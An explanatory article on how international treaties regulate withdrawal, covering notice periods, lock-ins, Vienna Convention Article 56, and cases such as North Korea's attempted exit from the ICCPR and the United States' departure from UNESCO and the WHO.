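# Withdrawal clauses, notice periods and lock-in periods in international treaties

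## What it means to leave a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. States use treaties to ban weapons, limit emissions and run shared laboratories, and most of these treaties have a short article near the end on how a member may leave. A member withdraws when it lawfully and formally leaves a treaty by its own decision and the treaty stays in force for the others. Some treaties use the word "denunciation" instead of "withdrawal".

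Withdrawal terms differ widely. A party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can leave three months after giving notice. The parties to the agreement behind ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, had to wait ten years before they could give notice. Negotiators write such terms partly to keep members from leaving, and the history of treaties that contain them gives some evidence of which terms have worked.

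### Consent and the duty to perform

A treaty binds a state only if the state agrees to it. Usually a representative signs the text and the government later ratifies it, which formally commits the state to the treaty's obligations. Once the treaty is in force for the state, it must perform those obligations in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to. Both rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which also supplies the default rules on exit. The convention covers only treaties that its own members concluded after it came into force for them, which was 1980 at the earliest. Many of its rules also count as customary law, which binds states without any treaty, but Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, calls it an open question whether the rules on exit do.

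A right to leave is compatible with this strict duty because states consent to the exit clause along with the rest of the treaty. A member may leave under the treaty's own terms, on one of the few general grounds in the Vienna Convention, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If a treaty has no provision on ending or leaving it, Article 56 of the Convention sets a presumption against withdrawal, with two exceptions.

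### Withdrawal and its neighbours

Termination ends a treaty for every party, whereas a treaty with many members normally continues when one of them withdraws. If a treaty has only two parties, withdrawal by either one terminates it, as happened when President Jimmy Carter gave notice in 1978 under the United States' defence treaty with Taiwan. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty with many members stays in force even if membership drops below the number that first brought it into force, unless the treaty sets a minimum number of parties. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women sets one, and lapses if its parties fall below six.

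During a suspension, the states concerned remain parties to the treaty but stop performing it, and they must do nothing to obstruct its resumption.

A state that signs a treaty but never ratifies it has not withdrawn, because it never became a party. It must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. When the United States "unsigned" the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, it was declaring that it would not join.

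People most often confuse withdrawal with breach, since in both cases a state stops doing what it promised. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the American law professor Laurence Helfer distinguishes the two. Withdrawal is public because the departing state has to tell its partners, while states that break a treaty often hide the fact. Helfer also asks why any government would leave openly when it could cheat in private with little risk of detection.

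A state that leaves a treaty by the proper procedure acts lawfully. After it has left, the treaty's own tribunal cannot hold it responsible for no longer meeting its obligations, and the other members cannot use the treaty's sanctions against it. They also do not gain the right to suspend their own obligations, as they would after a serious breach. They can still exclude the state from the benefits of membership, where the treaty's subject matter allows this, or put pressure on it by means outside the treaty.

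Lawfulness separates exit from breach more reliably than openness does because, as Helfer concedes, some breaches are also open. A government may publicly break a rule in order to get it changed. Exit also does not always damage a state's reputation less than breach. Helfer expects an orderly withdrawal to do little harm to a state's reputation for keeping its word, but thinks that leaving an international organisation, or a broad package of commitments, may do more lasting damage than breaking one promise.

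A state that ignores the conditions in a treaty's withdrawal clause remains a party, and it breaches the treaty if it stops performing its obligations. Even a valid withdrawal does not erase responsibility for earlier conduct. After Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held that it could still hear complaints about what the state had done before the denunciation took effect.

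### The parts of an exit clause

Article 28 of the *Paris Agreement* (2015), the climate treaty, is a useful example because it is short and contains most of the usual parts of a withdrawal clause. A party may withdraw at any time after the agreement has been in force for it for three years, by giving written notice to the depositary. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the depositary receives the notice, or later if the notice names a later date. A party that leaves the parent treaty, the United Nations climate convention, also counts as having left the Paris Agreement.

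The Paris Agreement has a lock-in period of three years, during which a new party may not give notice of withdrawal, and a notice period of one year, which runs from the notice to the end of membership. The exit delay is the shortest time in which a member can lawfully leave, and it equals the notice period plus whatever remains of the lock-in. For a new party to the Paris Agreement, the exit delay is four years. After two years of membership it is two years, and from the third anniversary onward it stays at one year because only the notice period still applies.

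How long a lock-in binds a state depends on when it starts. In the Paris Agreement, it starts when the agreement enters into force for each party, so a state that joins late is still locked in for the full three years. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which founded the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, set a single seven-year lock-in for all parties, starting when the convention entered into force in September 1954. It therefore ended in 1961, and on that wording, states that joined in later decades never faced it.

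The length of a notice period can also depend on when in the year a member gives notice. Under Article 26 of the ITER Agreement (2006), a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gave notice. The wait is therefore two years if the member gives notice on the first day of a financial year and one year if it does so on the last.

The notice goes to the depositary, the government or official that keeps the treaty. For the Paris Agreement this is the UN Secretary-General, and for ITER it is the Director-General of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The depositary checks that the notice is in proper form and informs the other parties. By default the notice must be in writing, and if the person who signs it is not the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister, the other parties may ask for proof of authority. It is usually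 a letter of two or three paragraphs. The sender may take it back at any time before it takes effect. South Africa gave notice to leave the International Criminal Court in October 2016 and revoked it after its High Court ruled the notice unconstitutional in February 2017.

Like most withdrawal clauses, Article 28 does not require a state to give reasons for leaving. Arms control treaties are the main exception. A party could leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union only if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests", and it had to state what those events were. The departing state alone decided whether this test was met. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention has no such test, but a state that leaves must fully explain its reasons.

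Some clauses also make the effective date of withdrawal depend on outside events. Withdrawal from the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war, normally takes effect one year after notice. But if the state is in a conflict when it gives notice, it remains bound until peace is concluded and protected persons have been released and repatriated.

Some duties continue after a state leaves a treaty. Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention, the state no longer has to perform the treaty, but any right or obligation that arose while it was a member remains. The state also remains subject to any of the treaty's rules that bind it as customary law. Drafters can extend other duties beyond withdrawal by including a survival clause. For example, a party that leaves ITER still owes its contribution to construction costs and, if it leaves once the machine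 is operating, its agreed share of decommissioning costs.

### Six types of clause

To see how much these clauses vary, Helfer went through the drafting handbooks that the UN published in 1951, 1957 and 2003, along with model clauses from the Council of Europe and the International Labour Organization. He found that they cluster around six types:

1. treaties that a state may leave at any time;
2. treaties that a state may not leave for a fixed number of years;
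3. treaties that a state may leave only at fixed intervals;
4. treaties that a state may leave on a single occasion only, which the text identifies by a period of time or an event;
5. treaties that a state leaves automatically when it ratifies a later agreement;
6. treaties with no provision on leaving.

Helfer's 2012 chapter lists five types because it treats treaties without a withdrawal clause separately. Both versions of the list sort treaties by when a state may leave, not by how much notice it must give or whether it must explain its decision. The NPT and the treaty of the International Criminal Court therefore both fall under "at any time", although their clauses have little else in common. According to Helfer, the most common clause requires twelve or six months' notice, sometimes along with a lock-in period.

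| Treaty | Lock-in period | Notice period | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement, Article 28 | Three years, counted for each party | One year | No |
| ITER Agreement, Article 26 | Ten years; the host party may not withdraw at all | To the end of the financial year after the year of notice | No |
| CERN Convention, Article XII | Seven years from the convention's entry into force | To the end of the financial year after the year of notice | No |
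| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article X | None | Three months | Yes, a statement of the extraordinary events |
| ABM Treaty (1972), Article XV | None | Six months | Yes, a statement of the extraordinary events |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997), Article 20 | None | Six months, longer for a state at war | Yes, a full explanation |
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | None | One year, longer for a state at war | No |
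| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998), Article 127 | None | One year | No |
| Treaty on European Union, Article 50 | None | Two years, unless an exit agreement takes effect sooner or all members agree to extend | No |
| Whaling Convention (1946), Article XI | None; exit only on 30 June of any year | Notice by 1 January of the same year | No |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | No exit clause | No exit clause | No exit clause |

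Only the three weapons treaties in the table require a departing member to give reasons, and none of them has a lock-in. They also have some of the shortest notice periods, although a sudden departure could endanger the remaining members. The treaties for the two laboratories have the longest lock-ins. When a member leaves a laboratory, the others are left to pay for a machine that is half-built or already running.

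### Who decides at home

International law lets each country determine who may decide to withdraw from a treaty. In most countries, the executive has done so alone. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer, 2019) reports that 43 of 190 written constitutions have any provision on leaving or ending treaties, and that all but four of those require the legislature's approval for at least some treaties. In the United States, the president decides in practice. President Carter's notice to Taiwan led to a lawsuit, which the Supreme Court dismissed in 1979 as unsuitable for judges to decide. In the United Kingdom, Prime Minister Theresa May meant to give notice of withdrawal from the European Union on her own authority after the 2016 referendum, but the UK Supreme Court held in the Miller case that Parliament had to approve first. Parliament did, and the government gave notice on 29 March 2017.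 Other states need not follow such disputes closely, because notice from an official of the proper rank generally ends membership under international law even if it violated the withdrawing country's constitution.

### Durability and compliance

A treaty's durability, or how long states stay members, is different from compliance, or whether they do what the treaty requires while they are members. Suppose two of a treaty's ten members routinely break it. If those two leave, membership falls by a fifth, but the share of members in compliance rises from 80 to 100 per cent. If a strict exit clause keeps them in, membership stays at ten and the violations continue.

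Helfer thinks that negotiators face a real trade-off in choosing how easy to make withdrawal. When exit is easy, states may leave as soon as a treaty becomes inconvenient, and their partners, expecting this, invest less in carrying it out. When exit is very hard, a state whose costs have risen unexpectedly may stay and cheat. He describes a permissive withdrawal clause as a safety valve for members that would otherwise become habitual violators. He argues from incentives and does not measure the effect, but his argument is enough to show why a long membership list is poor evidence that a treaty works.

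North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, but the UN took the position that it could not. In 2000 North Korea submitted a long-overdue report on its performance. A count of members would include it as a state that stayed, but would not show whether people there enjoy the rights in the covenant. Those who examine the country's reports have to assess that.

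## Why states write exit clauses, and why they make exit slow

A government deciding whether to join a treaty wants to know how it could leave. Once it is a member, it would prefer that its partners found leaving difficult. These wishes lead to opposing arguments about how easy a withdrawal clause should make it to leave.

### Exit as insurance

The first argument is that the right to leave works like insurance. Governments sign treaties without knowing how they will turn out. Elections can change what a country wants, other members can behave unexpectedly, and an international court can read the text in a way its drafters never intended. If the treaty goes badly, a state with a right to leave can stop its losses. Knowing this, more states will join. They will also accept deeper duties, which require larger changes in what they already do, as Helfer argues in *Flexibility in International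 Agreements*.

A right to leave is only one way of dealing with this uncertainty. A treaty can also expire after a fixed term, allow a state to suspend its duties in an emergency, or let it refuse a single rule and remain a member. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that only about 6 per cent of the agreements in her sample had no withdrawal clause, no emergency clause and no end date. Negotiators therefore nearly always want some protection, but not necessarily a right to leave.

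Leaving also stops only some losses. A state that quits a pollution treaty no longer has to pay for cutting its own emissions, but it still suffers from everyone else's. A state could often stop its losses without a withdrawal clause by breaking the treaty, but it would then lack the protection from penalties that lawful exit gives. International law has a doctrine that excuses a state when circumstances change fundamentally, but its conditions are narrow and states have hardly ever invoked it successfully. Helfer suspects the doctrine fell out of use because withdrawal clauses offer an easier way out that nobody can contest.

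*Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, gives a reason to think that the insurance an exit clause offers matters most to states that expect to be outvoted. In its model, an international organisation has a core of members that can win any vote and a weak bloc that cannot. The weak bloc gains an amount b from the original bargain, but the core can later pass a policy that shifts an amount x from the weak bloc to itself, leaving the weak bloc with b − x. If no member may leave, x can exceed b, and a weak state that foresees this will not join. If members may leave freely, the weak bloc will leave once b − x falls below zero, so a core that wants to keep it must hold x at or below b. The paper cites the European Union's eastern enlargement, before which the candidate states successfully demanded a right to leave because the existing members had given up most of their vetoes.

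In this model, the clause restrains the core even though no state uses it. Daßler and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that an unused exit clause has no effect. Their warning applies to any attempt to judge exit clauses by counting withdrawals.

The claim about deeper duties is more doubtful. Deep duties usually need enforcement, and a member can escape punishment by leaving. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) models this problem for federations whose member governments may secede. In that model, an exit option helped only when it was better than membership. Options of moderate value made the members worse off because they weakened compliance. Richardson and Stähler (2017) reach a mixed result for international agreements that members may leave. In their model, the best agreement always falls short of full cooperation, but it is ambitious enough that some member might at some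 point want to leave.

### Exit as opportunism

The second argument is that drafters should restrict exit because, once the treaty is in force, easy exit tempts members to leave or to threaten to. Partners who expect this "under-invest in reliance", a phrase Helfer quotes from the law professor Edward Swaine. Helfer treats this argument as one side of a trade-off. In a study of the ozone treaties, John Setear, another American law professor, went as far as to say that an outright ban on leaving was presumably best.

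The temptation to leave a treaty depends on what the treaty provides. Members of a trade agreement get lower tariffs in each other's markets, and a state that leaves loses them. Helfer concludes that drafters of such treaties can allow easy exit at little risk. Treaties on common standards, such as a shared language for air traffic control, are also fairly safe from quiet cheating, because a state that departs from the standard alone mostly harms itself. But a state that leaves a treaty protecting the ozone layer still enjoys the protection that the remaining members pay for. Economists call such protection a public good, and the fear of opportunism is well founded for treaties that provide one.

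Actual clauses do not reliably follow this logic. The International Monetary Fund lends to countries in financial crises, and the stability it provides also benefits outsiders, so it should have been hard to leave under the public-goods argument. But it has a withdrawal clause, which Daßler and colleagues note that Poland, Cuba and Indonesia used between 1950 and 1965.

Easy exit also need not drive out the most cooperative members first. Helfer describes a 1984 experiment in which John Orbell and colleagues had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by cheating, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all cheat. Players were then offered a fixed payment to quit. The experimenters expected the cooperators to take it, since they earned less than the cheats. Instead, more of the cheats left, which the experimenters put down to the cooperators' sense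 of obligation to the group. Governments may not behave like volunteers in a laboratory, however.

Whether an exit right discourages partners from investing depends on how much they would lose if a member left and how likely they think that is. A country that has cut its tariffs can raise them again, but one that has paid for part of a particle accelerator cannot undo the spending. If members rarely use the right to leave, their partners may invest anyway.

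Even if all these premises hold, it does not follow that treaties should ban withdrawal. Helfer objects that Setear considers only states that are already members, and that a ban gives states still deciding whether to join a reason to stay out. But Helfer accepts that a ban can suit a small group whose members are all needed. In 2003, for example, the five states around the Caspian Sea agreed a convention on its environment that could enter into force only after all five had ratified it, and the drafters removed a withdrawal clause that an early version had included. If a global climate treaty had the same ratification rule, any country could block it.

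### Notice periods and lock-ins as a compromise

Delay is a compromise between the two arguments. A member can still leave, but it must keep meeting its obligations until its exit takes effect, and its partners have time to prepare. According to Koremenos, details such as the notice period are meant to stop states from using the exit clause opportunistically.

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, match the type of delay to the type of problem. They expect longer notice periods where there is an enforcement problem, meaning that members have an incentive to defect while others cooperate. Under fishing quotas, for example, each country gains by overfishing as long as the others hold back, and it would gain most by leaving the treaty just before a good season. A long notice period takes away the benefit of surprise. The temptation returns every season, so members need protection for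 the life of the treaty, which a notice period provides.

They expect longer waiting periods before withdrawal, like the lock-ins of the Paris Agreement and CERN, when a treaty is meant to solve a commitment problem. In a commitment problem, a government makes a promise that it means at the time but will later want to drop. For example, a government might invite a foreign company to build a power station and promise not to seize it. The promise is easy to keep before construction, but seizing the station becomes attractive once it is running. The company mainly needs protection until it has earned back its outlay, and a lock-in at the start of the treaty can provide that. Helfer reports that their data supported both expectations.

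### Design or habit

All of this assumes that negotiators choose the wording of an exit clause for a reason, but they may simply copy it. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, point out that the same government lawyers and officials advise on many treaties in a field. Approving a clause they have approved before makes their earlier advice look sound and hides any uncertainty about the new clause. People also come to like what they have seen often, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Peacock and colleagues expect this to matter most where a mistake seems likely to have minor consequences, and agreeing to 24 months' notice instead of 12 has little immediate effect on a state. Copying also happens in international loan contracts, which routinely contain a standard clause on equal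 treatment of creditors even though its meaning is largely unknown and it exposes governments to lawsuits.

There is evidence that states do not simply copy exit clauses from other treaties. Helfer reasons that if the clauses were boilerplate, treaties in the same field would have nearly identical ones, but he found wide variation. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) note in *Exit Clauses* that more than half of the notice periods in Koremenos's sample differ from the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months. Koremenos argues in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book, that states tailor their agreements to the problem rather than follow a uniform template.

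But variation among exit clauses shows only that states did not all copy a single template. Clauses would also vary if each ministry copied from its own past treaties, and Peacock and colleagues found that states favour both longer notice and the types of clause they have signed before. Helfer concedes that negotiators may not have designed every clause, but he still starts by assuming rational design. That assumption seems reasonable for treaties whose terms the parties fought over. In a routine agreement, a twelve-month notice period may be weak evidence of what the parties feared.

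### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two arguments conflict. A state is considering a ten-year treaty. Membership will be worth +4 a year to the state with probability 0.7 and −10 a year with probability 0.3. The state learns which value applies immediately after joining. If it is −10, the state leaves as soon as it lawfully can.

If the treaty forbids exit, the expected value of joining is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2, so the state stays out. With an exit delay of one year, it can lose at most 10, and the expected value is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25. With a delay of four years, as for a new party to the Paris Agreement, it can lose at most 40, and the expected value is 16. The insurance argument is correct here, because the state would join with a right to leave but not without one.

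A partner in this example must invest 6 at the start and earns 2 a year for as long as the state remains a member. With a one-year delay the partner is sure to get back only 2, but with a four-year delay it is sure of 8, which more than covers the investment.

| Exit delay | Expected value to the joining state | Partner's certain return on an investment of 6 | Expected value to a more doubtful state |
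|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 0 | 16 |
| One year | 25 | 2 | 10 |
| Three years | 19 | 6 | −2 |
| Four years | 16 | 8 | −8 |
| Exit forbidden | −2 | 20, but only if the state joins | −44 |

Each extra year of delay lowers the joining state's expected payoff by 3 and raises the partner's certain return by 2. With a delay of at least three years, the certain return covers the investment's cost of 6. A partner that decides by expected return would invest even with a one-year delay, because it expects 14.6, compared with 16.4 under a four-year delay. The longer delay changes its decision only if it cannot risk a loss or if the investment is much larger. If the investment cost 15, for example, the partner would invest with the four-year delay but not with the one-year delay. The case of a larger investment fits the long lock-ins at CERN and ITER, where members pay for expensive machines.

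The size of the possible loss also matters. If the joining state lost 50 a year in the bad case instead of 10, its expected value would be 13 with a one-year delay and −32 with a four-year delay. That may be why weapons treaties have such short notice periods, since a state that fears for its survival will not agree to wait four years. Koremenos and Nau's reasoning implies that these treaties should have long notice periods, because the temptation to cheat on an arms limit is strong.

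Helfer argues that a strict exit clause, or a ban on leaving, also discourages states that are less serious about complying from joining. The last column of the table illustrates this. The doubtful state, which has a 0.6 chance of the bad case, would join with a one-year delay but not with a four-year delay, while the more confident state would join either way. Slow exit is a crude screen, though, because it keeps out a sincere government with unstable politics and lets in one that intends to cheat and so does not care how long lawful exit takes. It is also of little use for a treaty on a public good such as the climate, because such a treaty needs the half-hearted states too.

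These numbers leave out three things, one of which is reputation. If leaving damaged the state's standing by 20, the expected value with a one-year delay would fall from 25 to 19, and the state would stay if the bad case were mild. Governments try to limit this damage. In 2005, the United States withdrew from a protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes over consular rights. According to Helfer, a State Department official stressed that the country would obey the judgments already given against it, and that 70 per cent of the parties to the main convention had never joined the protocol.

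The example also assumes that the state obeys the treaty until it leaves. A government facing four years of losses at 10 a year may stop complying after the first year. The partner then receives 2 instead of the certain 8, the same as under the short delay, and the state is violating a treaty it still belongs to.

Finally, the example leaves out bargaining. A state may give notice without wanting to leave, and Helfer points out that the notice period gives it time to demand better terms and to stay if it gets them. Powerful states are best placed to do this, because their departure hurts the other members more, and a longer notice period gives them more time to negotiate. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, taking its funding with it, and rejoined after putting pressure on both to change.

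## Treaties that say nothing about leaving

Negotiators can slow exit only if they write a clause about it, and some write none. The United Nations Charter, the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights are silent treaties, with no provision on withdrawal, denunciation or termination. The treaty that founded Euratom, the European atomic energy community, was originally silent too. Drafters leave out exit clauses for different reasons. Helfer attributes the UN Charter's silence partly to the 1930s, when Germany, Italy and Japan used their right to leave the League of Nations and so escaped even its mild sanctions.

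### Article 56 step by step

Article 56 of the Vienna Convention applies only if a treaty has no provision on withdrawal or termination. If the treaty has an end date but no withdrawal clause, its members have to wait for that date to leave. If it has neither, the presumption against withdrawal applies unless a state that wants to leave shows that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice.

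The parties' intention can be hard to establish. Zuccari (2026), in *The African States' Practice of Withdrawal*, suggests that this exception fits treaties whose negotiators agreed that members could leave but not on what terms. Often negotiators did not even agree that members could leave. In 1958 a conference in Geneva adopted four conventions on the law of the sea, and some delegations wanted withdrawal clauses in them. The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the 1966 text on which the Vienna Convention is based, describes the debate. Some delegates thought that a right to leave made no sense in a treaty codifying existing law, while others thought that states already had such a right under customary law. The conference rejected a withdrawal clause for the codifying conventions by 32 votes to 12, with 23 abstentions. It also rejected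 one for the convention on fishing, which created new law, by 25 votes to 6, with 35 abstentions.

These votes show that the delegates did not want a withdrawal clause, but they do not prove that every delegate meant to forbid withdrawal. In 1971 Senegal denounced the conventions on fishing and the territorial sea, complaining that they benefited richer and better-equipped countries. The United Kingdom replied that no party could denounce them unilaterally and refused to accept that Senegal had left.

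Helfer traces the longer history of the exception for the nature of the treaty through the Commission's reports. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed a presumption against exit, with an exception for classes of treaty such as alliances and trade agreements. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock listed the treaties that states could leave: those on trade, alliances, technical cooperation and arbitration, and the founding treaties of international organisations. He also listed those they could not leave: treaties that fixed a boundary, made peace, provided for disarmament or codified general international law.

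The Commission adopted neither scheme. Its members disagreed about whether the type of treaty alone could imply a right to leave, and the majority decided that it was only one piece of evidence of what the parties had intended. Their draft therefore made intention the only exception. At the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention, the United Kingdom proposed the exception based on a treaty's nature, which its delegate said was for treaties "intrinsically temporary in character". The final text does not include that explanation or any list of treaties.

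### Whether Article 56 is customary law

Every treaty discussed here that has no withdrawal clause is too old for the Vienna Convention to cover directly, so the convention's Article 56 can apply to these treaties only as customary law. Customary law arises when states consistently follow a practice and regard it as legally required.

Mark Villiger, who wrote a commentary on the Convention, doubts that Article 56 stated customary law in 1969 but argues that it has since become customary. At first there was little state practice to use as evidence. Zuccari reports that 19 of the 25 withdrawal notices the UN Secretary-General received between 1950 and 1970 concerned obsolete treaties, which states had little reason to dispute.

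The twelve months' notice has the weakest claim to be custom. The International Law Commission observed that twelve months was the more usual period in treaties of indefinite duration, and it preferred a longer period to a shorter one to protect the other parties. Its commentary gives only these practical reasons, although Zuccari writes that the Commission explicitly called the period new law. States have often ignored the twelve-month period. The United States apparently meant its 2005 withdrawal from the protocol on consular disputes to take effect immediately, and Zuccari lists its October 2018 notice under a similar protocol on diplomatic relations as another breach.

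### North Korea and the covenant

In August 1997 a UN sub-commission of 26 human rights experts considered a draft resolution asking North Korea to respect people's right to leave the country. It also asked for a report, due since 1987, on the country's performance under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). North Korea warned that it would withdraw from the covenant if the resolution passed. The experts adopted it on 21 August by 13 votes to 9, and two days later the foreign minister notified the Secretary-General of the withdrawal. He called the withdrawal an act of self-defence that no international rule or procedure could restrict. Evatt (1998), in *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*, describes it as the first notice of withdrawal since the covenant came into force in 1976.

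The UN Secretariat replied on 23 September with an aide-memoire, a written statement of its legal position. It later sent the aide-memoire to all the parties with the United Nations' *Notification de la Republique populaire democratique de Coree* (1997). The Secretariat accepted that North Korea had never joined the Vienna Convention and that the covenant predated it, but held that the Convention generally reflected customary international law. It then examined Article 56.

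As evidence of the negotiators' intention, the Secretariat pointed to exit provisions in closely related texts. States can withdraw a declaration under Article 41 of the covenant that lets other parties complain about them. They can also denounce the covenant's Optional Protocol, which the same negotiators drafted alongside it, the 1965 convention against racial discrimination and the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. The Secretariat concluded that the negotiators had left an exit clause out of the covenant on purpose. The related texts are good evidence that the negotiators knew how to write such a clause, but weaker evidence that they considered and rejected one, because the Secretariat also noted that nobody seems to have raised the idea in the long debates on the covenant.

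On the nature of the treaty, the Secretariat argued that human rights treaties express universal values from which states should not retreat. But many human rights treaties have withdrawal clauses, so a right to leave must be compatible with human rights treaties in general. The Secretariat replied that the covenant was among the minority without such a clause, so the argument again depends on what the drafters intended.

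*General Comment 26*, issued in December 1997 by the Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that supervises the covenant, reaches the same conclusion by much the same route. It adds that the covenant's rights belong to the people living in a state's territory, so a new government, or a new state on the same territory, cannot take them away. The Committee had already applied this principle when Yugoslavia broke up. But the principle would apply equally to the convention against racial discrimination, which also protects individuals yet expressly allows states to denounce it. The evidence about the drafters' choices is therefore the stronger part of the Committee's case.

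In October, North Korea wrote that it had no difficulty with the covenant itself and demanded the annulment of the resolution. In November, it confirmed its withdrawal orally. The Secretary-General then told all the parties that North Korea could leave only if every one of them consented. Denmark refused, which was enough to block the withdrawal. North Korea then gave way in practice, submitting its overdue report in 2000 and taking part when the Committee examined it the following year.

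North Korea thus remained bound by the covenant because it has no withdrawal clause, but staying placed little burden on the country. The Committee had sent 17 reminders about the report without result, and the government said throughout that its citizens already had all the rights in the covenant. The NPT, by contrast, has an express withdrawal clause, which North Korea could invoke when it later announced its departure.

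The Netherlands had more at stake. In 1987 the Committee decided that the covenant's ban on discrimination covered social security, so the Dutch government faced considerable changes to its benefits laws. According to Evatt, it considered denouncing the covenant, received legal advice that it could not, and took the matter no further. This is better evidence that the lack of a withdrawal clause can keep a state in a treaty, although the government might have decided to stay anyway.

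### Members that left and came back

Governments have been more willing to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause when the treaty founded an international organisation. Indonesia announced that it was leaving the United Nations in January 1965, after Malaysia, with which it was in conflict, took a seat on the Security Council. The Soviet Union and eight East European allies left the WHO from 1949 onwards. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO in the early 1950s.

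The organisations did not accept that these states had ceased to be members. The WHO and UNESCO classed them as inactive, and when Indonesia returned in September 1966, the UN treated its absence as a pause in cooperation. Indonesia came back by a simple declaration, whereas a new applicant would have needed a recommendation from the Security Council, which any permanent member could have vetoed. The returning states generally accepted this account, and several paid part of the dues for the years they had missed.

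Helfer reports that legal scholars such as Michael Akehurst took the pattern as strong evidence that customary law forbids withdrawal from a treaty that doesn't mention it, since even the states that had left eventually agreed that they had never lawfully done so. Helfer thinks the pattern may instead show that forbidding withdrawal is a poor way to promote cooperation, because governments under enough pressure left anyway. The payments fit either reading, since they could be a penalty for breaking the rule or a sign that the state wanted to take part again.

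The two readings are compatible, because Akehurst is discussing what the law forbids, while Helfer asks whether a ban on leaving works in practice. But the evidence for a legal ban is weaker than it looks, because a state that agrees it was merely inactive avoids having to apply again, and so has a reason to agree whatever it thinks of the law. The UN is also a doubtful example of a closed treaty. The 1945 San Francisco conference, which drafted the Charter, adopted a statement that the organisation did not mean to compel a member to stay if exceptional circumstances made it feel bound to leave. A departing member could cite this as proof that the parties intended to allow withdrawal.

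UNESCO's members responded to the departures in 1954 by adding a withdrawal clause to the constitution, on a proposal from the United States. A notice of withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the following year. A departing member still owes its debts but can leave before paying them.

The United States has used the clause repeatedly. It left at the end of 1984, returned in 2003, left again at the end of 2018 despite owing about $600 million, and returned in 2023. In July 2025 it gave notice once more, and that withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. The East European states also left and returned, but under a constitution that did not mention withdrawal. Since the United States did the same under an express clause, it is hard to argue that the constitution's silence is why those states returned.

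### The United States and the WHO

The WHO's constitution has never had a withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress passed a joint resolution reserving the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations to the WHO for the current fiscal year. The other members accepted the United States on those terms.

President Donald Trump ordered the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) on 20 January 2025. According to the US health department's *Fact Sheet*, the United States formally left on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice. It had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports that the WHO considers the withdrawal incomplete until the United States pays, and that the State Department said the country would pay nothing before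 leaving.

A senior health department official told ABC News (2026) that the WHO's constitution does not oblige the United States to pay on exit. This argument is weak because the constitution does not give the United States a right to leave either. That right comes from the 1948 terms, which include the duty to pay. A better argument would be that this duty creates a debt but does not delay the exit, as at UNESCO. The wording of the resolution is compatible with both this view and the view that the United States must pay before its exit takes effect.

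The amount is also unclear. Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* takes its figure from WHO documents covering 2024 and 2025, and notes that "current fiscal year" could also include part or all of 2026. CIDRAP gives $278 million. *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO* (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026) puts the debt at over $130 million, roughly one year's dues.

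At the end of January 2026, the WHO and the United States still disagreed about whether the country was a member. The WHO had put the question on the agenda for its Executive Board's February meeting, and its secretariat said it would follow the member states' guidance. The United States had already stopped taking part and paying, and the WHO had no way to make it resume.

Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would also leave the WHO. It had not reserved a right to withdraw, so its legal case depends on Article 56 or the agreement of the other members.

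### Consent, breach and changed circumstances

A state that cannot rebut the presumption in Article 56 still has a few ways to leave. One is to get the consent of all the other parties under Article 54, which can take any form, even if the treaty went through elaborate ratification. This is realistic for a treaty with two or three parties, but the covenant had 140 when North Korea tried to leave, and Evatt thought it highly unlikely that all of them would agree.

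Article 60 covers material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate or suspend the treaty. When a treaty has more than two parties, the others can expel the violator or end the treaty only if they agree unanimously. A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend its own obligations only if the breach radically changes every party's position, as might happen if one member of a disarmament treaty rearmed. One member's breach therefore does not entitle another to withdraw unilaterally. The right to suspend a treaty after a breach does not extend to rules on the humane treatment of people.

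Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach of the treaty, or use Article 62 to leave a treaty that fixes a boundary. In North Korea's case, the Secretariat found that a critical resolution from a body outside the covenant changed neither the circumstances nor the obligations.

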